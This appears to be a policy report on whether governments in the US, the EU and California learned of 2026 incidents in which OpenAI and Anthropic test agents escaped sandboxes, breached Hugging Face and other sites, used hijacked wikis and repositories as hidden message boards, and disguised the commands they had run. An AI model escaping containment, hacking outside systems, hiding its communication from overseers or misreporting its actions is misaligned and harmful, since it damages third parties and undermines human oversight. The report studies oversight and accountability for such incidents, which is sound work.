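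The notification lag depends on when OpenAI "discovered" the failure, which is harder to establish. If the discovery was on 20 July, the lag may have been a day or less. If it was on 27 June, when staff saw agents using Artifactory as a way into the network and left them running, the lag was more than three weeks. If it was in late May, the lag was about eight weeks. OpenAI's account of that period mentions telling JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about a security flaw, but it doesn't mention telling any government.

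A reporting duty might not have helped, because someone at OpenAI had to recognise there was something to report. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or grasp how much the agents' communication mattered. What others had seen of the problem evidently hadn't reached the people who would have had to report it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules for escalating misbehaviour inside the company. Its description of the new protocol covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention governments.

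### What officials heard

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated openly with law enforcement and other government authorities about its findings. A person familiar with the matter said the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. If so, officials probably heard of OpenAI's role shortly before the public did. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, a Reuters story of 23 July, names Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, as one official who was briefed, but does not give the date.

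The content of these briefings matters as much as their timing. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but it left out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on those only after the technical report came out in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington in the last week of July to press for the quick release of the company's latest model. It is unclear whether the officials he met knew that OpenAI staff had seen the agents misbehaving a month earlier.

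OpenAI began containing the agents before any government is known to have demanded it. In the first hours of 20 July, before it had linked the activity to Hugging Face, it shut down the agents' footholds and disabled 311 repositories that they had been using as message boards.

Two months later some government bodies heard from OpenAI again, this time as affected parties. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that on 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about what its models had done online, and that governments ran some of the websites involved. According to DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026), the agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website.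 The notices went to whoever ran the affected site. An agency told that a model got past its security can repair its own website, but it may have no responsibility for AI and no reason to tell an agency that does.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and blamed misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

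It is unclear whether Anthropic told any government before it told the public. Its disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to look. If so, one company's failure served as a warning to another, which is the benefit that Kolt and colleagues expected from reporting. But Anthropic could have learned of the failure from OpenAI's public statement, without a confidential channel through a government.

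Meta and Google also had test incidents. Google's happened in May, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in July did not prompt the company to acknowledge it, but a press report in September did. It is unclear whether Meta or Google had privately told a government about its incident.

### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress started asking questions within ten days of OpenAI's announcement. The first letter on the list was bipartisan.

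| Date | Who wrote to OpenAI | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat), who lead a House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing |
| 10 August | Greg Casar, a House Democrat | Answers and the agents' logs |
| 9 September | Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management | Documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October |
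| 9 September | Richard Blumenthal, a Senate Democrat | An explanation of newly reported misbehaviour and limits on outside auditing |
| 10 September | Chris Van Hollen, a Senate Democrat | Immediate access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information on the models' risks |

In their letter, Ogles and Ramirez expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the attack while it was happening (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar pointed him to its public presentation at Black Hat, a security conference. In his letter, Casar called it "insufficient" because it didn't include the logs (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). His request had no legal force, and OpenAI gave him an explanation but not the raw evidence.

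METR's team learned more because OpenAI had invited it to conduct a review. It could study transcripts of the agents' actions, and in about 7% of those it evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run different commands. But OpenAI had set the dates for the review, and the team did not investigate when the company first knew of the misbehaviour. Hawley complained that the team couldn't query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Both could be right, since Hawley was asking about more than METR had set out to examine.

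Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, as CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports. The best public evidence for this is OpenAI's own technical report, which describes the decision on 27 June to let the tests run. Voluntary disclosure therefore gave the senator much of his case, and a company that saw this might decide to publish less.

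Blumenthal wrote after journalists had exposed the German wiki. His letter describes a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than OpenAI had disclosed (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI responded to Hawley's and Van Hollen's inquiries by saying it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

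The state attorneys general had more leverage than any individual legislator, because they can sue. In their August letter, they said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, many of which they enforce.

### The FTC and the White House

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can also compel companies to produce documents. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. If so, the intrusion can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have given the FTC more to ask about.

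The day before, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An outside auditor might well have learned sooner that OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Also, an auditor who reports to a company's board may never tell the government anything.

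On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. This gives companies an obvious official to tell about AI failures. They had none in June, when Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak. The appointment does not by itself require any company to report a failure.

### Which measures would create a duty to report

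By late November, the only federal proposals that would require developers to keep reporting failures were bills Congress had not passed. The inquiries cover events officials already know about, and the voluntary measures depend on companies' goodwill.

| Measure | Status | What developers have to tell the government |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's inquiry | Letter of 9 September | Answers to one set of questions |
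| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September | What the FTC asks for |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| October practices from CAISI, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Incidents and near misses, if they choose to |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Covered incidents, within 15 days |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Major safety incidents |
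| American AI Security Act | In two House committees | Models and test information before release |

Lawmakers were interested in mandatory reporting before the intrusion. A House bill introduced on 25 June would have required developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a model in an emergency, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the act's reporting duty, which covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system the company offers to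 others.

OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because it began in a structured test and an internal research model did most of the damage. A government lawyer might answer that the agents left the test once they entered somebody else's servers, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial product. A reporting law should not leave room for this dispute over an incident that OpenAI had announced two days before the bill appeared. Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) find in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that existing state reporting laws arguably did not cover the intrusion either.

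Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about a risk. This test would cover serious security failures before they hurt anyone. They also suggest that a company still dealing with an incident could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later.

The deadline would matter too. If a law had covered the takeover of Artifactory and given OpenAI 15 days from 5 July, when its staff discovered the takeover, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the agents' attack on Hugging Face ended. If the 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack. Only a much shorter deadline, or the quick first notice that Arnold and Llerena suggest, would have given officials a realistic chance to intervene. They would also have needed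 to see a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed.

Anthropic's draft bill would send reports of major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These evaluators would make it harder for a company to overlook or hide a problem. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and no other federal agency could suspend one. These limits reflect Anthropic's experience in June and would have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown in the form it took. They would also give developers less reason to fear reporting.

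The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models for at least 30 days before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would make the voluntary testing under Trump's June order a legal requirement. But like other testing tied to releases, it would probably miss internal models such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

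Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could remove existing reporting duties. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but the revised text had not appeared a week later.

Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but expects divided government to make the timing uncertain. A reporting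 law needs either Trump's agreement or enough votes to override his veto. A committee can issue a subpoena without either, so the new Congress will probably find it easier to investigate the next failure than to require companies to report it.

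## The European Commission's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act already imposes the kind of reporting duty that Congress has not passed. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before enforcement could begin.

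### What developers must report

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to say what they might do to correct the problem. A model has systemic risk if it could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations).

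Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident counts even if it leads to one of these harms only indirectly. A break-in is not on the list, so it counts only if it leads to a harm that is. It might do so by exposing personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right.

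The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" is, but the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that have signed it.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
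|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's own definition doesn't mention. But the Code is voluntary. Companies sign it because following it is a convenient way to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act.

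The AI Office can also request information from a developer under Article 91, without waiting for a report, to check whether the company is complying. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases it can restrict the model in the EU or have it withdrawn.

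The AI Office also accepts tips through a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a separate channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The size of the fine

Press reports often quote the wrong penalty. The Indian Express gave a range from €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover up to €35 million or 7%. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, gave €35 million for the gravest violations and €15 million for breaches involving "high-risk" systems. Both described penalties for other parts of the Act. The top tier is for banned practices. These include AI apps that "undress" people, which the EU prohibited from 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

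Article 101 sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) correctly reports. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation.

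### What Brussels heard in July

On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them. According to The Indian Express, one official said the companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public" and would send more information.

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after discovering it. If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission even sooner, well within the Code's five-day limit. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving weeks earlier, but there is no sign that anyone told the Commission then. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, so it too told the Commission before it told the public. It is unclear whether it had told any American agency.

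The companies briefed officials promptly, but doing so probably did them little harm. OpenAI gave a day's notice of news it was about to publish anyway. The Commission could not yet fine either company for staying silent. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, had reported a year earlier that the Commission would rely on alerts from independent experts until its full powers arrived. Still, both companies knew that those powers were days away and that they would be dealing with the same officials afterwards. The briefings therefore don't show how a company behaves when it faces no prospect of a penalty.

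### The requests of August

The first requests for information (RFIs) must have gone out by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, although Mondaq's summary dates them to 29 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

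There were in fact two sets of questions, which press reports tended to merge. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and was about copyright. The other was about safety and security, and went to developers of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says it covered:

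- protection against theft of a model, whether by people or by other AI systems
- the access that outside evaluators get, and what the developer does with their recommendations
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That question is relevant to the July intrusion, but the published topics don't include a request for companies to list their incidents.

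### A report about a wiki, and none about RubyGems

The next case was DseWiki, a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. ABC Color reports that the researchers who exposed it counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July, and attributed them to 3,103 agents. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report about the case, but would not say when it had done so.

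The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that the timing is "the whole question", which seems right. If OpenAI reported the incident to Brussels during the weeks when its leaders knew about it and journalists didn't, the legal channel gave officials information that the public didn't have. If the report arrived after the press coverage began, the AI Office could already have read about the incident in the newspapers.

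OpenAI may not have been required to file the report, since messages on an abandoned website don't obviously amount to serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights or property. Hennis (2026), writing for a consultancy that sells compliance training, makes this point in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. OpenAI said at the time that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Euronews (2026). Hennis replies in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the AI Act does have a standard and the wiki case fell below it.

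The RubyGems incident looks more serious. In May OpenAI's systems got into the site, which distributes software packages. Its operator stopped accepting new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI says its systems used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. In September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

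Some accounts treat this as a breach of the law, including Soares (2026), who writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* is more careful and notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI could argue that four days without new registrations is neither irreversible nor serious harm to property. The Code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but a company can also dispute whether a breach was "serious".

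So OpenAI reported the case that caused less visible damage and did not report the other. The legal threshold doesn't explain this well. OpenAI may have filed the wiki report because of the publicity, or because it had become more cautious by the time it understood what had happened. Without the filing date, it is impossible to tell which.

### Old requests and new questions

On 14 October Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. She named no companies. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient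 and then sent them requests about the summer's incidents.

These were most likely the August requests rather than a new step. Virkkunen's three topics were the same as in August. When she met Portuguese journalists on 9 November, she described only two rounds of questions to the companies. All of them had answered the first, a general round in August, and the second had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* dates the second round to 6 November. She may have left out a request made between the two, but nothing else points to one.

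The November questions are the first on the public record that are clearly about the incidents themselves. The Commission asked the two companies:

- how many incidents there had been
- what kinds of incident had happened in Europe
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had since corrected their practices

The Commission was asking for these basic facts more than three months after the July briefings. Virkkunen said that incident reports had arrived but did not give her a complete picture, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

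Each incident report describes one event, so someone still has to assess the reports together. The AI Office had been trying to do this with outside help. On 9 October it held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss models escaping human control. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts warned that leading developers had inadequate safety practices and that many incidents might be going unreported.

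The new questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators when she spoke to the panel in October. There may be good reasons to start with the two companies whose incidents are best documented, but both also briefed the Commission in July. Other developers may notice that briefing the Commission early led to more questions.

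### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Most of these incidents happened during training or tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to those stages. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

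Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, also say that current rules do not cover the testing phase. They have a reason to stress this gap because they want new legislation to fill it, but they were arguing for stricter control of AI companies, so they had no interest in helping those companies escape the Act.

The Commission says the Act does apply, but its representatives have given different accounts of when. In September it told Soares that developers' duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until retirement. Regnier made a narrower claim, that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans.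 Will they?*. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Commission could enforce the Act if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face, which has European customers, as an example. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

On the wording alone, Scannell has a good case for a model that no customer has ever used. The Commission has at least two replies. First, the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes, and an agent on somebody else's live servers is certainly operating in those conditions. It is less clear that OpenAI was "testing" there, since it never meant its agents to leave the sandbox. Second, the exclusion covers only what happens before a model goes on the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol,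 a commercial product, was also involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe by then.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. No court has ruled on the question. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office.

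The answer affects what the AI Office can find out as well as whom it can fine. An RFI under Article 91 must be for checking compliance with the Act, so a company could refuse to answer questions about activity the Act doesn't cover. The official's version would let the AI Office act once a model has escaped and done damage in Europe. It would not cover earlier warnings that stayed inside the company, such as the takeover of OpenAI's package store. The "entire lifecycle" version would cover them, but it is harder to reconcile with Article 2.

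### Whether the channel made a difference

The Commission clearly learned some things before the public did. It is less clear that it learned them before other governments, because OpenAI was in contact with American officials over the same day or so in July. The other two OpenAI cases don't show that the Commission learned first, since the filing date of the wiki report is secret and there was no formal report on RubyGems.

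| Incident | What Brussels received |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | A briefing before the announcement of 21 July |
| Three breaches (Anthropic) | A briefing before the announcement of 30 July |
| DseWiki (OpenAI) | An incident report by 7 September, date withheld |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Contact with the AI Office, but no formal report when Euractiv asked in September |

According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of this kind to the AI Office, but she gave no dates.

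The record doesn't show more reporting after the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August than before. The two briefings came before that date, and OpenAI still hadn't filed a report on RubyGems weeks after it. This suggests that fines aren't the main reason companies report, but four incidents are far too few to settle the matter, and the briefings may have been a response to the approaching date. In the model of self-reporting described earlier, a fine matters much compared with the damage from exposure only if it is both large and likely. A 3% fine could be very large, but nobody knows how likely it is, because the Commission has never fined a developer of a general-purpose model for failing to report.

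The power to demand answers has a better record. Virkkunen says every company replied to the August requests. Before August, answering the Commission's questions was optional, and she had told the European Parliament that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory when the powers took effect, Agence Europe reports. The companies might have answered anyway, but refusing now risked a fine. By contrast, OpenAI could refuse to give Representative Casar the agents' logs without breaking any law.

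There is no public sign that the Commission has ordered a remedy. It has announced no fine, no restriction on a model and no finding that either company broke the Act in connection with these incidents. Regnier says the rules are working because they have forced developers to give information to regulators, but he declined to give details. Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls the requests a necessary first step but not enough.

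There are practical reasons for caution. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and an earlier Agence Europe report said 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Europe also depends on American companies for access to the models. After the US export orders, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again. The same official said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because it relies on American technology.

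The Commission's strongest powers also don't fit these incidents well. It can have a model taken off the European market, but that would have little effect on a research model that was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. He suggested that regulators could restrict models' access to the internet until the developer has fixed the safety problem. Such an order would address how the agents escaped, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act lets it regulate a company's tests.

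## California's incident reporting law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before Europe could enforce its own reporting law. SB 53 covers OpenAI and Anthropic, but state officials said it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

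### What companies have to report

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Every such developer must report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also, among other things, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical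 safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changing or copying them, leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

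A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or say how it will respond.

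Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers must also give Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. These are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. For a model like the internal one behind most of the July attack, the summaries could be more useful than incident reports because they are required even when nobody has been hurt. But the company writes them itself, so they will leave out any danger it hasn't noticed.

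Nobody can obtain the incident reports or the summaries through a public records request. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, legislators, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027 Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. CalMatters pointed out before the law took effect that the public won't learn from this report which models were dangerous.

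The law protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report internally. Contractors are excluded, and an engineer outside the safety team who noticed OpenAI's agents using a message board might not qualify.

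The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. In the earlier hypothetical example of a company deciding whether to report, removing a fine of this size barely changed the decision because reputational damage mattered far more.

### Why the July intrusion did not count

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of an incident mostly depends on how much harm a model causes. Its definition of catastrophic risk also mentions autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control, and OpenAI's agents did both.

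The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because the agents hurt nobody. A catastrophic risk would have materialised only if the attack had contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing in the public accounts suggests losses on that scale.

The provision on deception is the only one that doesn't require harm, and a lawyer could have argued that it obliged OpenAI to report. METR had found agents disguising which commands they had run. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. But the state would also have had to show that the agents were trying to get around OpenAI's own controls or monitoring, and that the way they did it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. People could reasonably disagree about that,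 and the state's view that OpenAI had no duty to report is probably the safer reading.

The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies. If OpenAI decides that one doesn't, it files nothing, and Cal OES never sees its reasoning. The officials could assess the July intrusion only because it had become public another way.

A mandatory report might not have told California officials much anyway. If the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company's public announcement. The four items on the form would also have contained less information than the announcement. The case for a lower reporting threshold is therefore strongest for incidents that a company would otherwise keep to itself, such as the takeover of OpenAI's package store a few weeks earlier.

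### How the threshold became so high

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It was written by Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who also wrote SB 53. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and be able to shut down their models, and it would have clarified their legal liability. Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting but thought the bill might hold back innovation. He then commissioned the California Report, on which Wiener based the narrower SB 53.

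Legislators narrowed the new bill again before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from 11 September, lists changes that answered opponents' concerns. The changes dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that caused harm. Without the last change, a loss of control that hurt nobody might have counted as an incident. An earlier committee analysis describes a version that would also have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, which the final law does not require.

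Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's analysis lists two industry groups that opposed the bill and three that would oppose it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. So the gap that became visible in July 2026 was partly a concession made to pass the law. A stricter bill might not have become law, since Newsom had already vetoed one.

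### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to widen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, and to strengthen the security measures that stop models from getting past internal controls. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

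Accounts differ on which bill OpenAI previously opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says that OpenAI opposed "the bill in 2024", but Wiener didn't introduce SB 53 until January 2025, so this probably refers to SB 1047. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. The committee's list of opponents doesn't include OpenAI, but a company can lobby without taking a formal position. On balance, OpenAI seems to have changed its mind about SB 53.

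OpenAI had several possible reasons. It said stronger safeguards for its own models had needed substantial engineering work and had delayed research at "great cost". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said competitors might find such work and delays harder to absorb. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a blog post from September, argues that the companies whose engineering caused the problem were largely writing the response to it. It also objects that remedies such as audits and outside evaluators don't address how companies isolate models during tests. That criticism is fair for many of the September proposals but less so for OpenAI's August request, which was partly about isolating models during tests.

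The request was also narrow. OpenAI defined a potential serious incident as one in which a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this definition well, but several other incidents fit it poorly. For example, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki without obviously compromising anything confidential.

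### The governor's order and the October proposals

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that check AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires companies to use these organisations or auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

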